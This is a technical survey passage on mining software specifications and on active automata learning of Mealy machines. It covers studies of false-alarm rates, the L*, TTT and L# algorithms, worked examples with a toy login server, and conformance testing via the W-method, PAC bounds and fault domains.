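*How Good Are the Specs?* (Legunsen, Hassan and colleagues, 2016) and its extended version, *How Effective are Existing Java API Specifications for Finding Bugs* (Legunsen, Al Awar and colleagues, 2019), report a much larger study. The researchers ran the tests of 200 open-source Java projects, plus 2.1 million automatically generated tests, while a monitoring tool checked for violations of 199 rules about Java's standard library. Other researchers had written 182 of these rules by hand from the library's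 documentation, and a miner had produced the other 17.

Legunsen and colleagues kept 17 of 223 mined rules. They left out the other 206 because each was too large to understand, concerned graphics libraries that few of the projects in their study used, or required a particular order among unrelated calls.

The researchers inspected some of the violations and classified each one as a bug or a false alarm.

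| | Hand-written rules | Mined rules |
|---|---|---|
| Rules monitored | 182 | 17 |
| Violations inspected | 652 | 200 |
| Too hard to classify | 12 | 10 |
| Bugs | 110 | 4 |
| False alarms | 530 | 186 |
| False alarms as a share of those classified | 82.81% | 97.89% |

The 114 violations classified as bugs came from 97 distinct bugs. Two of these had already been fixed, and the researchers reported the other 95 to the projects' developers. By the time of the extended version, the developers had accepted 76 and rejected three. The hand-written rules found almost all of these bugs. Three of the four bugs that the mined rules found were duplicates, which left one new bug, in which a program removed the first item from a list without checking whether the list was empty. The inspections and bug reports took an estimated 1,200 hours.

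One rule shows where many of the false alarms came from. It requires a program stepping through a collection with a Java iterator to call `hasNext()`, which checks whether any items are left, before each call to `next()`, which fetches one. The hand-written version of the rule produced 157 violations, of which four were bugs. A program violates the rule if it checks that a list is not empty and then fetches the first item without calling `hasNext()`, even though this is safe. One of the mined rules was very similar, and 98 percent of its classified violations were false alarms. The mined rule correctly described what programmers usually do, but breaking it was nearly always harmless.

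Mining is only part of the problem, since more than four in five alarms were false even for rules people wrote from documentation. The 17 mined rules also came from a single research group, so the 97.89 percent figure may not hold for other miners. Legunsen and colleagues later repeated the study on 18 larger projects and again found that most violations, about 86 percent, were false alarms. This time they used only hand-written rules, because the mined ones had added so little.

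Earlier papers had reported much lower false-alarm rates. Legunsen and colleagues surveyed 17 papers on mining. Seven of them gave rates, which ranged from 0 to 73.9 percent. Researchers reported the bugs they found to the developers in only two of the 17 studies. In the others, they either decided for themselves what counted as a bug or did not look for bugs.

### Giving more weight to better code

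Le Goues and Weimer's *Specification Mining With Few False Positives* (2009) has one of the lowest rates in that survey, 5 percent. They argue that miners produce so many false rules because they treat all code as equally good evidence. They compare mining to learning English grammar from high school essays, where it makes sense to rely on the students who passed.

Le Goues and Weimer's miner looks for simple rules of the form "*b* must follow *a*", such as "close must follow open". It lists up to 20 possible paths through each procedure in the source code and estimates how trustworthy each path is. Code counts for more if it probably runs often, is readable and has not changed much recently, and for less if a programmer copied and pasted it. Le Goues and Weimer used rules they had already classified as valid or false to determine how much each measure should count. The most informative measure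 was how often the code was likely to run. Whether its last editor was a frequent contributor to the project made no significant difference.

They compared the new miner with two earlier ones, ECC and WN, on seven Java programs totaling 866,000 lines. ECC, by Dawson Engler and colleagues, treats departures from a common pattern as likely mistakes. WN, by Weimer and George Necula, focuses on error-handling code. The new miner had a normal setting, which balanced finding valid rules against avoiding false ones, and a precise setting, which only tried to avoid false ones.

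| Miner | Valid rules | False rules | Share false | Procedures that broke a valid rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECC | 13 | 2,508 | 99% | 50 |
| WN | 68 | 567 | 89% | 426 |
| New miner, normal | 49 | 107 | 69% | 740 |
| New miner, precise | 20 | 1 | 5% | 265 |

The precise setting produces a list of 21 rules that someone could check in an afternoon, but it finds fewer than a third as many valid rules as WN. Code quality also affected the results of WN, the older miner, when Le Goues and Weimer left it unchanged. WN found 75 valid rules from the most trustworthy 60 percent of paths, as many as from all of them, but only 56 when they discarded 40 percent of the paths at random.

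This is good evidence that weighting reduces the number of false rules, but it doesn't resolve the problem Legunsen and colleagues later found. The 5 percent is the share of *rules* that were false, while the 97.89 percent is the share of *violations* that were not bugs. A rule can count as valid and still produce mostly false alarms, as the iterator rule probably would. The method also needs the source code and its version history, so an evaluator who has only recordings of a black box could not use it.

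### Shell commands and computer chips

Some recent miners work without source code. One is *Caruca* (Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues, 2025), a tool for Unix terminal commands such as `rm`, which deletes files. A language model reads a command's user manual and lists the options and arguments the command takes. Caruca then runs the command with many combinations of these in an isolated copy of the file system and records what changes. For `rm`, it generates more than 8.7 million combinations of arguments and starting conditions.

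Because Caruca chooses its own inputs, it doesn't depend on what a log happens to contain. Its results are preconditions and postconditions, not rules about order. For example, `rm` deletes a path that points to a file, but fails on a directory unless the user adds the option `-r`. Lamprou and colleagues compared the results with hand-written descriptions of 60 commands and found them correct for 59. The exception was `git`, which needs a specially prepared folder that Caruca cannot set up. Some of the hand-written descriptions were wrong in cases their authors had not tested. According to one, `grep`, which searches text, always handles each line independently, but this is false when a user asks it to count the matching lines.

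Lamprou and colleagues state that Caruca "treats commands as correct" rather than testing them. If `rm` deleted the wrong file, Caruca would include this in its description. This is reasonable for checking scripts that *use* these commands, because a script's author needs to know what `rm` will actually do. With Caruca's descriptions, an existing bug-finding tool caught the known bugs in all 12 test scripts. Ammons and colleagues likewise used rules about an interface to find bugs in the programs that called it, not in the interface itself.

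*AutoFlows++* (Nadimi and Zheng, 2026) uses traces recorded from a system-on-chip, a single chip that combines processors, memory caches and other components. Nadimi and Zheng write that specifications of how these components communicate are usually missing, ambiguous, incomplete or wrong. Mining the traces is difficult because many exchanges happen at once and their messages are mixed together.

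Suppose processors A and B both request data from a cache. The cache then sends a request to the main memory, replies to A, receives the memory's reply, and replies to B. The cache replied to A before the memory had responded, so the memory request must have been for B. A miner that only looks for events that often follow each other can easily assign that request to A. AutoFlows++ first splits the trace by pairs of components, which makes it easier to match replies to requests. It then joins the matched messages into longer exchanges, using their positions in the original trace to choose between possible combinations.

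In traces from a chip simulator and from artificial examples, between 92 and 99 percent of the messages fit into some exchange the tool had mined. Nadimi and Zheng call this share the acceptance ratio. It doesn't measure how many of the mined exchanges are real, so a model that allowed too much could also score well. The largest trace, from a simulated computer starting up Linux, had 8.4 billion messages. The tool processed it in 32 minutes and explained 92.15 percent of the messages, leaving about 660 million unexplained. Nadimi and Zheng suggest that such messages may point to protocol violations, unexpected interactions or exchanges that were never completed.

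AutoFlows++ also found exchanges, missing from the simulator's documentation, in which a cache discards unmodified data. The trace shows that these exchanges took place, but someone who knows how the cache is supposed to work would have to determine whether the documentation is incomplete or the simulator is behaving incorrectly.

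## How does a learner build a state machine of a system it can only query?

The three recorded scenarios from a file library don't show whether the library permits a third read in a row, but someone who can run the library can try it. Active automata learning algorithms, such as Angluin's L*, choose such experiments systematically until the results determine a state machine. The live system also supplies negative examples, which ordinary logs lack, because it refuses some sequences.

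### The machine and the two queries

Formally, a Mealy machine is a tuple (*I*, *O*, *Q*, *q*₀, *δ*, *λ*). *I*, *O* and *Q* are finite sets of inputs, outputs and states, and *q*₀ is the starting state. The function *δ*: *Q* × *I* → *Q* gives the next state, and *λ*: *Q* × *I* → *O* gives the output. For a sequence that begins with the input *i* and continues with *σ*, the outputs are

*λ*(*q*, *iσ*) = *λ*(*q*, *i*) *λ*(*δ*(*q*, *i*), *σ*),

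and the empty sequence produces no output. Two machines are equivalent if every input sequence produces the same outputs from both starting states.

For example, a small server accepts the inputs connect (c), login (l) and data (d). Each cell of this table gives the output and the next state.

| State | c | l | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | ok, Connected | err, Start | err, Start |
| Connected | err, Connected | ok, Logged in | err, Logged in |
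| Logged in | err, Logged in | err, Logged in | ok, Logged in |

The server is meant to accept data only after a login, but it has a fault. If a client sends data immediately after connecting, the server returns "err" but silently moves to the logged-in state.

The learner starts with only the list of inputs. In Angluin's setting, it queries a teacher who knows the machine. The teacher answers an output query *σ* with *λ*(*q*₀, *σ*), and an equivalence query with "yes" or a counterexample. Fortz and colleagues note that neither kind of query alone is enough to learn finite state machines in polynomial time.

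Vaandrager credits Doron Peled and colleagues with observing that a real system can take the teacher's place if the experimenter can reset it before each output query and uses tests to approximate equivalence queries. Angluin's original algorithm learned machines that only accept or reject a sequence. *Active Learning of Symbolic Mealy Automata* (Irie, Waga and Suenaga, 2025) credits Niese with extending the algorithm to Mealy machines.

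### Filling the observation table

L* keeps its results in an observation table. Each row stands for a sequence of inputs that brings the server to some state, and each column for a sequence to try from there. Each cell contains the last output. The rows in the upper part are candidate states. The lower part contains every upper sequence extended by one more input, except for sequences already in the upper part.

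At first, the upper part holds only the empty sequence, *ε*, and the columns are the single inputs c, l and d. The lower part holds the sequences c, l and d. The row for *ε* reads ok, err, err. The rows for l and d match it, so no experiment so far distinguishes the states they lead to from the start state. But the row for c reads err, ok, err, which matches no upper row.

A table is *closed* if every lower row equals some upper row. This one isn't, so L* moves c to the upper part and adds cc, cl and cd below. The row for cl is err, err, ok, which also matches no upper row, so L* moves cl up and adds clc, cll and cld below. The table is then closed.

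| Part | Sequence | c | l | d | Matching state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | *ε* | ok | err | err | Start |
| Upper | c | err | ok | err | Connected |
| Upper | cl | err | err | ok | Logged in |
| Lower | l | ok | err | err | Start |
| Lower | d | ok | err | err | Start |
| Lower | cc | err | ok | err | Connected |
| Lower | cd | err | err | ok | Logged in |
| Lower | clc | err | err | ok | Logged in |
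| Lower | cll | err | err | ok | Logged in |
| Lower | cld | err | err | ok | Logged in |

The table has 10 rows and 30 cells, but the learner can fill it with 21 runs of the server, because the outputs for a long sequence include the outputs for its prefixes. For example, the run clcc also fills the cells for c, cl and clc.

The table must also be *consistent*, which means that if two upper rows are equal, adding the same input to both sequences must again give equal rows. Here the three upper rows all differ, so the table is consistent. L* makes each distinct upper row a state. To find where an input leads, it extends the state's sequence by that input and looks for the upper row that matches. The row for cd equals the row for cl, so data leads from Connected to Logged in. The output of this transition, "err", is in row c, column d. The resulting machine has three states and is equivalent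 to the server, so the teacher confirms it.

### The path without a login

The learned machine contains the path c, d, d, with the outputs ok, err, ok. The second data message succeeds even though nobody has logged in. L* found this path because it tries every input from every state it discovers. Logs from well-behaved clients would probably not include the path, since those clients log in before sending data.

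Nothing in the model marks this path as a fault. The transition from Connected to Logged in on d has the same form as the one on l. The equivalence query can't expose the fault either, because it compares the hypothesis with the server, and both contain the path. If the designers had wanted a first data message to open a guest session, the same ten rows would describe a correct server. To call the path wrong, an evaluator needs a separate rule that data requires a login.

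### When the first hypothesis is wrong

The server was an easy case because, for any two of its states, some single input separates them. Vaandrager works through a machine with two states that no single input can separate. It behaves like a counter that runs from 0 to 2. Input b adds one and input a subtracts one, unless the counter is already at its limit. Input b always produces output B. Input a produces C when the counter is at 2 and A otherwise.

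In the initial table, the rows for *ε*, a and b all contain A, B. The table is closed and consistent, so L* proposes a machine with one state. The teacher returns the counterexample bba, for which the real system outputs B, B, C but the proposed machine outputs B, B, A.

L* adds the counterexample bba and its prefixes b and bb to the upper part of the table. The rows for *ε* and b are still equal, but appending b to each gives b and bb, whose rows differ in column a, where one has A and the other C. The table is therefore inconsistent, and *ε* and b must lead to different states. To make their own rows differ, L* adds the column ba, which is the appended b followed by the column label a. The new table has 9 rows and 27 cells, and it yields the correct machine.

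### How many queries L* needs

If two rows differ, they represent different states, because a deterministic system always responds the same way to the same inputs from the same state. The table therefore never has more distinct rows than the system has states. Let the system have *n* states and *k* inputs, and let *m* be the length of the longest counterexample. Each counterexample reveals at least one new state, so there are at most *n* − 1 counterexamples.

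Each counterexample adds at most *m* rows to the upper part of the table, and each upper row adds at most *k* lower rows. Inconsistencies add fewer than *n* columns in total. Angluin's accept-or-reject version starts with one column, so the number of cells grows at most in proportion to *kmn*². The version for Mealy machines starts with *k* columns, which adds a term proportional to *k*²*mn*.

This bound is polynomial. Choosing the experiments also affects the computation. Fortz and colleagues note that finding the smallest automaton that agrees with a fixed set of accepted and rejected sequences is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known.

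*Learnlib 10 Years Later* (2025), a report on the widely used LearnLib software, names how quickly the system responds to queries as one bottleneck. The computer running L* is rarely the slow part in practice, so later algorithms try to send fewer and shorter sequences.

### Shortening the counterexamples

Much of the waste in L* comes from the factor *m*. In the counter example, the rows for b and bba describe the same state, so one is redundant. Counterexamples from tests or from monitoring a live system can be thousands of inputs long, and L* adds a row for every prefix.

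*The TTT Algorithm* (Isberner, Howar and Steffen, 2014) illustrates the problem with a file that clients can open, read, write and close. A client can write only if someone set the file's access mode to read/write before opening it. The command for this, `chmod rw`, has no visible effect until someone opens the file and writes to it, so a learner may miss its significance at first. Monitoring might then produce a counterexample with 15 operations. Clients open, read and close the file twice, then someone sends `chmod rw`. Clients open, read and close the file twice more before one of them opens it and writes to it.

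Only three of the 15 operations matter: `chmod rw`, the last `open` and `write`. L* would add all 15 prefixes of the sequence to its table and repeat the irrelevant reads in many queries.

Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire found a way to extract a single useful ending from a counterexample. The learner cuts the counterexample at some point, replaces the part before the cut with a short sequence that leads to the same state in the hypothesis, and sends the resulting sequence to the system. The system's response contradicts the hypothesis when the cut is at the very beginning and agrees with it when the cut is at the very end. Somewhere in between, moving the cut past one input changes the result, and that input leads to a state that the hypothesis wrongly merges with another. A binary search finds this input in about log₂ *m* queries for a counterexample of *m* inputs, or about ten queries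 for 1,000 inputs. The inputs after it become a new column.

In the file example, that column would still contain eight operations, from the first `open` after `chmod rw` to the final `write`. TTT replaces such long endings with short ones, each made by putting one input in front of an ending it already uses. Its stored data are then the same as if the counterexample had been `chmod rw`, `open`, `write`.

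TTT also replaces the table with a discrimination tree, an idea from Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani. With a table, the learner runs every column's experiment from every row, even when one experiment would settle which state the row belongs to. With a discrimination tree, the learner uses each output to choose the next experiment and stops once the state is identified. For the example server, the first experiment is c, and the output "ok" means Start. After "err", the second experiment is l, where "ok" means Connected and "err" means Logged in. Once the three states are known, classifying the seven lower sequences this way takes 12 queries, compared with 21 cells in the table.

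TTT is named for its three trees. One holds a short path to each state, one is the discrimination tree, and one stores the endings compactly. In the worst case, TTT needs on the order of *kn*² + *n* log *m* output queries, the same as Rivest and Schapire's method.

Isberner and colleagues compared the algorithms on three models, with counterexamples of up to 3,000 inputs. The original L* ran out of memory on long counterexamples. On the largest model, a telephone system with 664 states and 32 inputs, Kearns and Vazirani's algorithm needed 670 times as many inputs as TTT when the counterexamples had 2,000 inputs, and Rivest and Schapire's needed up to 1,100 times as many. But on the smallest model, which has few loops, Kearns and Vazirani's algorithm needed fewer inputs than TTT once counterexamples reached 800 inputs, because those counterexamples contained little redundancy for TTT to remove.

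These ratios hold for very long counterexamples. Vaandrager reports a broader comparison that also counted the inputs sent to test hypotheses. In that comparison, TTT used on average 3.9 times fewer inputs than L*.

### L# and apartness

*A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues, 2021) presented L#, which stores everything observed so far in an observation tree instead of using a table or a discrimination tree. Each branch of the observation tree is a sequence of inputs with its outputs. Two states in this tree are *apart* if the same inputs, sent from both, have produced different outputs. No later observation can undo apartness, but two states that look equal may differ in the next experiment.

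L# keeps a *basis* of states that are all apart from one another, so each must be a different state of the real system. The *frontier* consists of the states one input beyond the basis. The algorithm applies four rules until the teacher confirms a hypothesis:

1. If a frontier state is apart from every basis state, it is new, and L# moves it into the basis.
2. If some input is still untried from a basis state, L# tries it.
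3. If a frontier state could still be either of two basis states, L# sends from it the inputs that separate those two.
4. If every input has been tried from the basis and no frontier state is new, L# matches each frontier state with a basis state it is not apart from. If the resulting machine fits the whole tree, L# submits it in an equivalence query.

The third rule always rules out at least one candidate state. Suppose Start and Connected are in the example server's basis, and L# is placing the state reached by l. The input c produces "ok" from Start and "err" from Connected. L# sends l followed by c, and c produces "ok", which rules out Connected. The output "err" would have ruled out Start, and any other output would have ruled out both.

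A refined version chooses each input after seeing the previous output. To identify the state after c, d, it first sends c. If the output is "err", it can send l without a reset, because c changes nothing in either of the remaining states. The single run c, d, c, l therefore identifies the state as Logged in, whereas the discrimination tree needed two runs.

The bound for L# is again on the order of *kn*² + *n* log *m* output queries. On models of network protocols and bank cards with up to 66 states, the actual number was between *kn* and 4*kn*. Vaandrager and colleagues found the refined version among the fastest on every model. But when they also counted the inputs used to test hypotheses, all the algorithms performed similarly, because testing took most of the effort.

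Saving output queries can also mean relying more on counterexamples. For the example server, the basic version of L# would first propose a one-state machine and need counterexamples to get further. L* needed none because it had tried every input from every state before proposing a machine. Memory also limits L#. Its prototype learned machines with hundreds of states but failed on an industrial model with 3,410 states and 78 inputs, whose observation tree would have needed about 25 million nodes.

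### Using known errors to save queries

Many systems reject most inputs in most states. A network protocol that opens with a handshake may accept only two or three kinds of message at that stage, yet a standard learner tries every kind, then tries more inputs after each rejection. Kruger, Junges and Rot (2026), in *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning*, adapted L# to systems whose errors are persistent, meaning that every output after a known error output is also an error, as with a closed connection. For these systems, the learner can stop each query at the first error.

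The learner can reduce testing further with a *reference*, a description of the sequences that do not lead to errors. A reference is sound if every sequence it excludes produces an error, and complete if it excludes every sequence that does. One example is a toy version of TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, with seven test sequences totaling 18 inputs. Stopping after the first expected error leaves 11 inputs. With a sound and complete reference, only one sequence of two inputs remains, a greeting followed by a key exchange.

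Kruger and colleagues also used models of components in ASML's chip-making machines. The largest has 115 states. With a sound and complete reference, the learner needed an average of 8,368 symbols to learn it, counting one extra symbol for each query. With a budget of one million symbols, ordinary L# found 27 states, and the version given only the information that errors persist found 73.

The reference in this experiment came from the finished model, which nobody would have in practice. Kruger and colleagues say that such references are not realistic for the ASML components. They consider cautious, sound references realistic for TLS, because someone can derive them from the public standard. These references always reduced the effort in their TLS experiments.

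A false assumption about errors is a serious risk for an evaluator. The example server returns "err" for the first data message and then accepts the second, so its errors are not persistent. A learner that assumed they were would stop at c, d, draw a transition to a dead end, and never send c, d, d, the one path that matters. In the TLS experiments, the version that assumes its reference is sound learned a wrong machine in 55.6 percent of runs when the researchers had deliberately altered the reference. A more cautious version uses the reference only to decide what to try first, so a wrong reference adds queries but does not make the learned machine wrong. However, this version also assumes that errors persist.

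### The mapper

A mapper, or adapter, sits between the learner and the system because a real server doesn't accept abstract inputs such as the letters c, l and d. It turns each abstract input into a real message and each real response into an abstract output. For "login", it might build a packet with a user name, a password and the session number from the server's previous reply, then reduce the response to "ok" or "err". With physical devices, the adapter may need to operate the hardware. For a smartcard reader, researchers built a Lego robot to press the keys.

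People build most mappers by hand. Fortz and colleagues call this work tedious and say it limits where people can apply active learning. For a protocol like TCP, the public standard gives the packet format and suggests which fields the mapper can hide. An undocumented system has no such standard, so someone must first find out what a valid message looks like.

The mapper also determines which faults the model can contain. If "login" always stands for a correct password, the learned machine won't include how the system responds to a wrong one. The evaluator could add a second symbol for a login with a wrong password and a third for an empty one, but each new input adds work in every state. In 2017 Vaandrager put the practical limit at roughly 100 inputs, mainly because of the effort needed to test hypotheses. One way he describes to stay below it is to merge inputs that usually occur together.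 Another is to start with a small subset of inputs and use the resulting model to find counterexamples for a larger set.

A mapper that hides too much makes a deterministic system look random. Vaandrager's example is a queue that holds at most two different values. Pushing a value returns "OK" if the queue accepts it and "KO" if the value is already there. If the mapper reduces every push to the same symbol and picks the values itself, two pushes in a row sometimes return OK, OK and sometimes OK, KO. The tool Tomte uses such contradictions to refine the mapper automatically. It starts by ignoring all data values and distinguishes them only where the outputs require it.

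Other algorithms learn about the data directly by building register automata, which can store values and compare new ones with them. According to Fortz and colleagues, current methods for learning these automata can test whether values are equal or which is larger, but cannot discover a fixed constant that nobody specified, such as a built-in limit of 500.

Irie and colleagues learn state machines whose transitions apply to whole sets of inputs, such as all numbers from 0 to 9. An ordinary observation table would need a column for every number. Their algorithm tracks a finite set of "essential" inputs, generalizes from these to ranges, and adds to the set when a counterexample shows that a range was wrong.

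### Resets, noise and timing

L* assumes that every query starts from the same state. The table for the example server took 21 runs, and therefore 21 resets. Resetting a program on the experimenter's own computer is easy, and saving and restoring the program's state can make it faster. Vaandrager reports an experiment in which this sped up learning by a factor of 1.7. A remote server may take minutes to restart, and its owner may not allow restarts at all.

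Some algorithms don't need resets. They send a sequence of inputs whose outputs reveal which state the system has ended up in, and continue from there. This works only if the system can return to states it has left. The example server has no "disconnect", so after c and l it stays in the logged-in state, and a learner without a reset could never examine the other two states again. Fortz and colleagues write that all such algorithms rest on assumptions that complicate their use in practice.

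Noise is harder to notice. If a network problem changed the output for l, c from "ok" to "err", the row for l would be err, err, err. It would match no upper row, and L* would add a fourth state that doesn't exist. If one query in a hundred returns a wrong answer, the chance of at least one error is 19 percent in 21 queries and almost certain in 1,000. The usual remedy is to repeat each query and take the majority answer. With three repetitions and independent errors, this triples the number of queries and still leaves about a 26 percent chance of a wrong majority somewhere in 1,000 queries. Researchers who learned models of Bluetooth devices repeated queries and discarded outliers. Newer methods need fewer repetitions or learn machines with probabilities, but Fortz and colleagues see no consensus yet on how to handle noise.

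Timing causes similar trouble. If the server logs clients out after a minute without messages, whether d returns "ok" depends on how long the learner waited, and a Mealy machine has no clock to express this. A Mealy machine also produces exactly one output per input, while a real system may send several messages or none. To fit TCP into a Mealy machine, Vaandrager and his colleagues had to eliminate timing-based behavior and the resending of lost packets. *Learning Mealy Machines with Timers* notes that the leading tools still cannot handle timing, although it is crucial in such protocols. Prototypes that handle timing exist, but they have trouble with larger systems or depend on unrealistic assumptions.

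### Scale and change

Even a polynomial number of queries can be too many, because systems made of several parts have very many states. Five independent components with ten states each have 50 states between them, but a single machine that describes all five has 100,000. Learning each component separately avoids this growth, and methods that do this have needed far fewer queries. Some of them require the user to know in advance which inputs belong to which component. Fortz and colleagues want methods that work on a wider range of systems without this knowledge.

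Systems can also change during learning. A software update can make earlier outputs wrong, but most algorithms treat the system as fixed. Adaptive learners reuse observations from an earlier version and check whether they still hold, though many must be told that a change has occurred. A recent framework called C3AL detects changes by itself and repairs the hypothesis as it learns, which takes fewer queries but much more computation.

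## When can a learner know that its model is complete?

L* finished with the example server when the teacher confirmed its three-state machine. A real server has no such teacher, so the learner can only run tests. At some point it has to stop and treat the lack of a counterexample as a "yes".

Tests alone cannot show that a model is complete. As Vaandrager and Melse (2024) argue in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, if the longest test has *N* inputs, a system could behave like the model for the first *N* inputs and differently afterward, and still pass every test. An active learner has the negative examples that Gold's learner lacked, but it still needs an assumption about the system to rule out different behavior beyond its longest test.

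### The combination lock

*Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (Moore, 1956) introduced combination-lock machines, which are difficult to learn even for someone who knows their size. One example is a lock with ten digit keys and a four-digit combination. It displays "open" after the last digit of the correct combination and "closed" after every other digit. A wrong digit sends it back to the start. The lock needs only four states, one for each number of correct digits entered so far, from zero to three.

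A learner that presses each key of a four-digit combination lock once sees "closed" ten times and proposes a one-state machine that always displays "closed". It can refute this hypothesis only by finding the combination. If it resets the lock before each attempt, each failure rules out one of the 10,000 combinations. After 9,999 failures, the lock might still open with the last combination, or it might never open. Choosing the order of attempts more carefully wouldn't help, because "closed" doesn't show how many digits were right. Larger locks require a longer search, and one with ten states has ten billion combinations.

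In Angluin's setting, the teacher would give L* the combination as a counterexample, sparing it this exponential search. Berg, Grinchtein and colleagues therefore call the equivalence query the true bottleneck of automata learning in *On the Correspondence Between Conformance Testing and Regular Inference* (2005). Answering this query takes exponential effort even when the tester knows the size of the system.

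### The W-method

If a tester is willing to assume that the system has at most *k* more states than the model, a finite set of tests is enough. M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and T. S. Chow in 1978 independently published a way to construct one, now called the W-method. Each test joins three pieces:

1. A sequence that reaches a known state. For the example server, these are the empty sequence *ε* for Start, c for Connected and cl for Logged in.
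2. Any sequence of up to *k* + 1 inputs, including the empty one.
3. A suffix from a set that distinguishes all the states of the model. For the server, c and l are enough, since c produces "ok" only from Start and l produces "ok" only from Connected.

If the system has at most *k* more states than the model and passes all these tests, it is equivalent to the model. Suppose the model has *n* states. The suffixes show that the *n* sequences in the first step lead to *n* different states of the real system, which leaves at most *k* others. Moving outward from these known states one input at a time reaches at least one new state at each step until none are left, so every state lies within *k* inputs of a known one. The tests then use one further input to try every transition, and the suffixes to check that the system continues as the model predicts.

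Suppose the example server has a second fault. Three login messages in a row from the start state, without connecting first, grant access. The server now has two extra states, which count the logins so far.

| State | c | l | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | ok, Connected | err, One login | err, Start |
| One login | ok, Connected | err, Two logins | err, Start |
| Two logins | ok, Connected | err, Logged in | err, Start |

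The other two states behave as before. The third login also returns "err", so the client gets no sign that it now has access.

L* misses the extra states at first. The sequences in its table that begin with l have at most two inputs, and the server responds to these as it did without the fault. Every cell is the same as before, so L* proposes the same three-state machine.

With *k* = 1, the W-method misses them too. The longest tests that begin at Start have three inputs, two from the second step and one suffix. The test lll produces three errors, as the model predicts, and ends just as the server grants access. With *k* = 2, the tests include lllc, the only one in the set that exposes the path. The model predicts "ok" for the final c because lll leaves it in the start state, but the real server returns "err" because the client is already logged in.

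With three known states, 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 middle sequences and two suffixes, the method produces 3 × 40 × 2 = 240 tests for *k* = 2. Many of these are duplicates or the beginnings of longer tests, so 126 runs cover them all. For *k* = 10, the method produces 1,594,320 tests before duplicates are removed. At one test per second, running them all on a server with three inputs would take more than 18 days.

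### Choosing *k*

For a fixed *k*, the number of tests grows polynomially with the size of the model, but it grows exponentially with *k*. Later variants send fewer suffixes, but the number of tests still grows in the same way. Frederick Hennie noticed the exponential growth in 1964 and called for methods that would still be practical when the number of states may increase appreciably.

A small *k* is hard to justify for a black box. Vaandrager and Melse point out that each additional yes-or-no variable can double the number of states in a program. They mention a learned model of the TCP server in the FreeBSD operating system, with 55 states and 13 inputs. If the learner had missed one such variable, the real server could have 55 extra states. Ruling this out with the W-method would take more than 10^62 middle sequences for each known state.

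Passing the tests for *k* = 2 is still informative. Vaandrager and Melse cite experiments in which Felix Hübner and colleagues automatically introduced bugs into two realistic programs, a speed monitor and an airbag controller. Tests from the W-method and a close relative were significantly better than conventional random tests at finding these bugs, even for behavior outside the assumed limit. However, these testers started from a specification, and small automatic changes to a correct program may be easier to find than a deliberately concealed backdoor.

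### Random tests

A tester who cannot put an upper bound on the number of states can settle for a weaker claim. Leslie Valiant's 1984 framework of *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning allows the model to contain some errors. Angluin contrasts such a probabilistic criterion with exact identification, in which the learner gets one guess and it must be exactly right.

In the PAC version of an equivalence query, the tester draws input sequences at random from some probability distribution and compares the system's outputs with the model's. Suppose the model is wrong on more than a share *p* of sequences from this distribution. The probability that *N* independent tests all miss the errors is then less than

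(1 − *p*)^*N*.

A model that is wrong on more than 1 percent of sequences (*p* > 0.01) has less than a 5 percent chance of passing 299 random tests. When the learner proposes several hypotheses, each wrong one could pass by luck. The tester can allow a 2.5 percent chance of this for the first hypothesis, 1.25 percent for the second and so on, which keeps the total below 5 percent. Each halving requires about 69 more tests.

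This calculation doesn't depend on the number of states or inputs, so it also works for very large systems. Its weakness is that the size of an error depends only on how likely a random sequence is to expose it. In random sequences of four inputs, with c, l and d equally likely, two of the 81 possible sequences, lllc and llld, expose the three-login path. A run of 299 tests would almost certainly include at least one of them. But if the path took eleven logins and the tests had twelve inputs, only two of 531,441 sequences would expose it, and only about one run in 900 would include either. The PAC guarantee would still hold, because a model that misses this path is wrong on far less than 1 percent of sequences.

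The choice of distribution matters even more. If the tester draws sequences from the traffic of ordinary clients, which always connect before they log in, the path has probability zero and adds nothing to the three-state model's error, however many tests the tester runs. This is adequate for predicting how the server will treat the same clients next month, but it does not protect against an attacker, who can send three logins on purpose.

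*Assessing Test Adequacy for Black-Box Systems without Specifications* applies the PAC framework to testing. Without a specification, a tester has no basis for estimating how many tests are needed or how complete an existing set is. The framework lets the tester estimate both by accepting some error, within a statistical tolerance. The paper demonstrates the approach on a small simulator of an SSH client, the program a user runs to log in to a remote computer.

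### Limiting the distance to unknown states

Vaandrager and Melse limit how far extra states can be from the known states, instead of how many extra states there can be. They describe a tester's assumptions as a *fault domain*, the set of machines that the real system might be. The traditional fault domain contains every machine with at most *m* states. Theirs, written U_*k*^*A*, contains every machine whose states can all be reached by a sequence from a set *A* (typically the sequences that reach the known states) followed by at most *k* arbitrary inputs.

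The argument for the W-method used this same distance, which followed from the limit on the number of states. Vaandrager and Melse prove that the W-method's guarantee needs only the distance, so the same tests cover much larger systems. The table gives the numbers for the three-state server model, with tests counted before removing duplicates.

| *k* | Tests | Most states, if the tester limits their number | Most states, if the tester limits their distance |
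|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | 240 | 5 | 31 |
| 3 | 726 | 6 | 94 |
| 10 | 1,594,320 | 13 | 206,671 |

For the FreeBSD model and *k* = 2, the new fault domain includes machines with up to 9,309 states, while the old one includes none with more than 57.

The improvement is greatest when a system has many extra states close to the known ones. Suppose one message sets a flag in the TCP server without any immediate effect, and a client can send this message from every known state. The flag may double the number of states, but each new state is only one input away from a known one. The tests for *k* = 1 would then be enough, with 183 middle sequences for each known state instead of more than 10^62. There is no such improvement for a combination lock, because its states form a single chain. The three-login path is also a chain, though a short one, and needs *k* = 2 under either assumption.

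Some small sets of tests lack the stronger guarantee. Vaandrager and Melse give the example of a turnstile that unlocks when someone inserts a coin. The SPYH method produces five tests for the turnstile's two-state model, and these are complete for machines with up to three states. But a faulty turnstile with five states passes all five tests, although each of its extra states is only one input away from a known one. It responds incorrectly to the sequence coin, push, coin, push, but correctly when an extra push comes first, as in one of the five tests.

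A tester can check whether an existing set of tests provides the guarantee. Vaandrager and Melse arrange the tests in an observation tree, as L# does, and give sufficient conditions. The tree must contain one state for each state of the model, and the tests must show that these states are all apart. Starting from each of these states, the tests must try every input sequence up to length *k* + 1 and identify the state each one reaches. Finally, if a state at the outermost level and one at an inner level match different known states, some test must separate the two directly. Without this last condition, a faulty system could give the expected response to each identifying test and still behave differently elsewhere.

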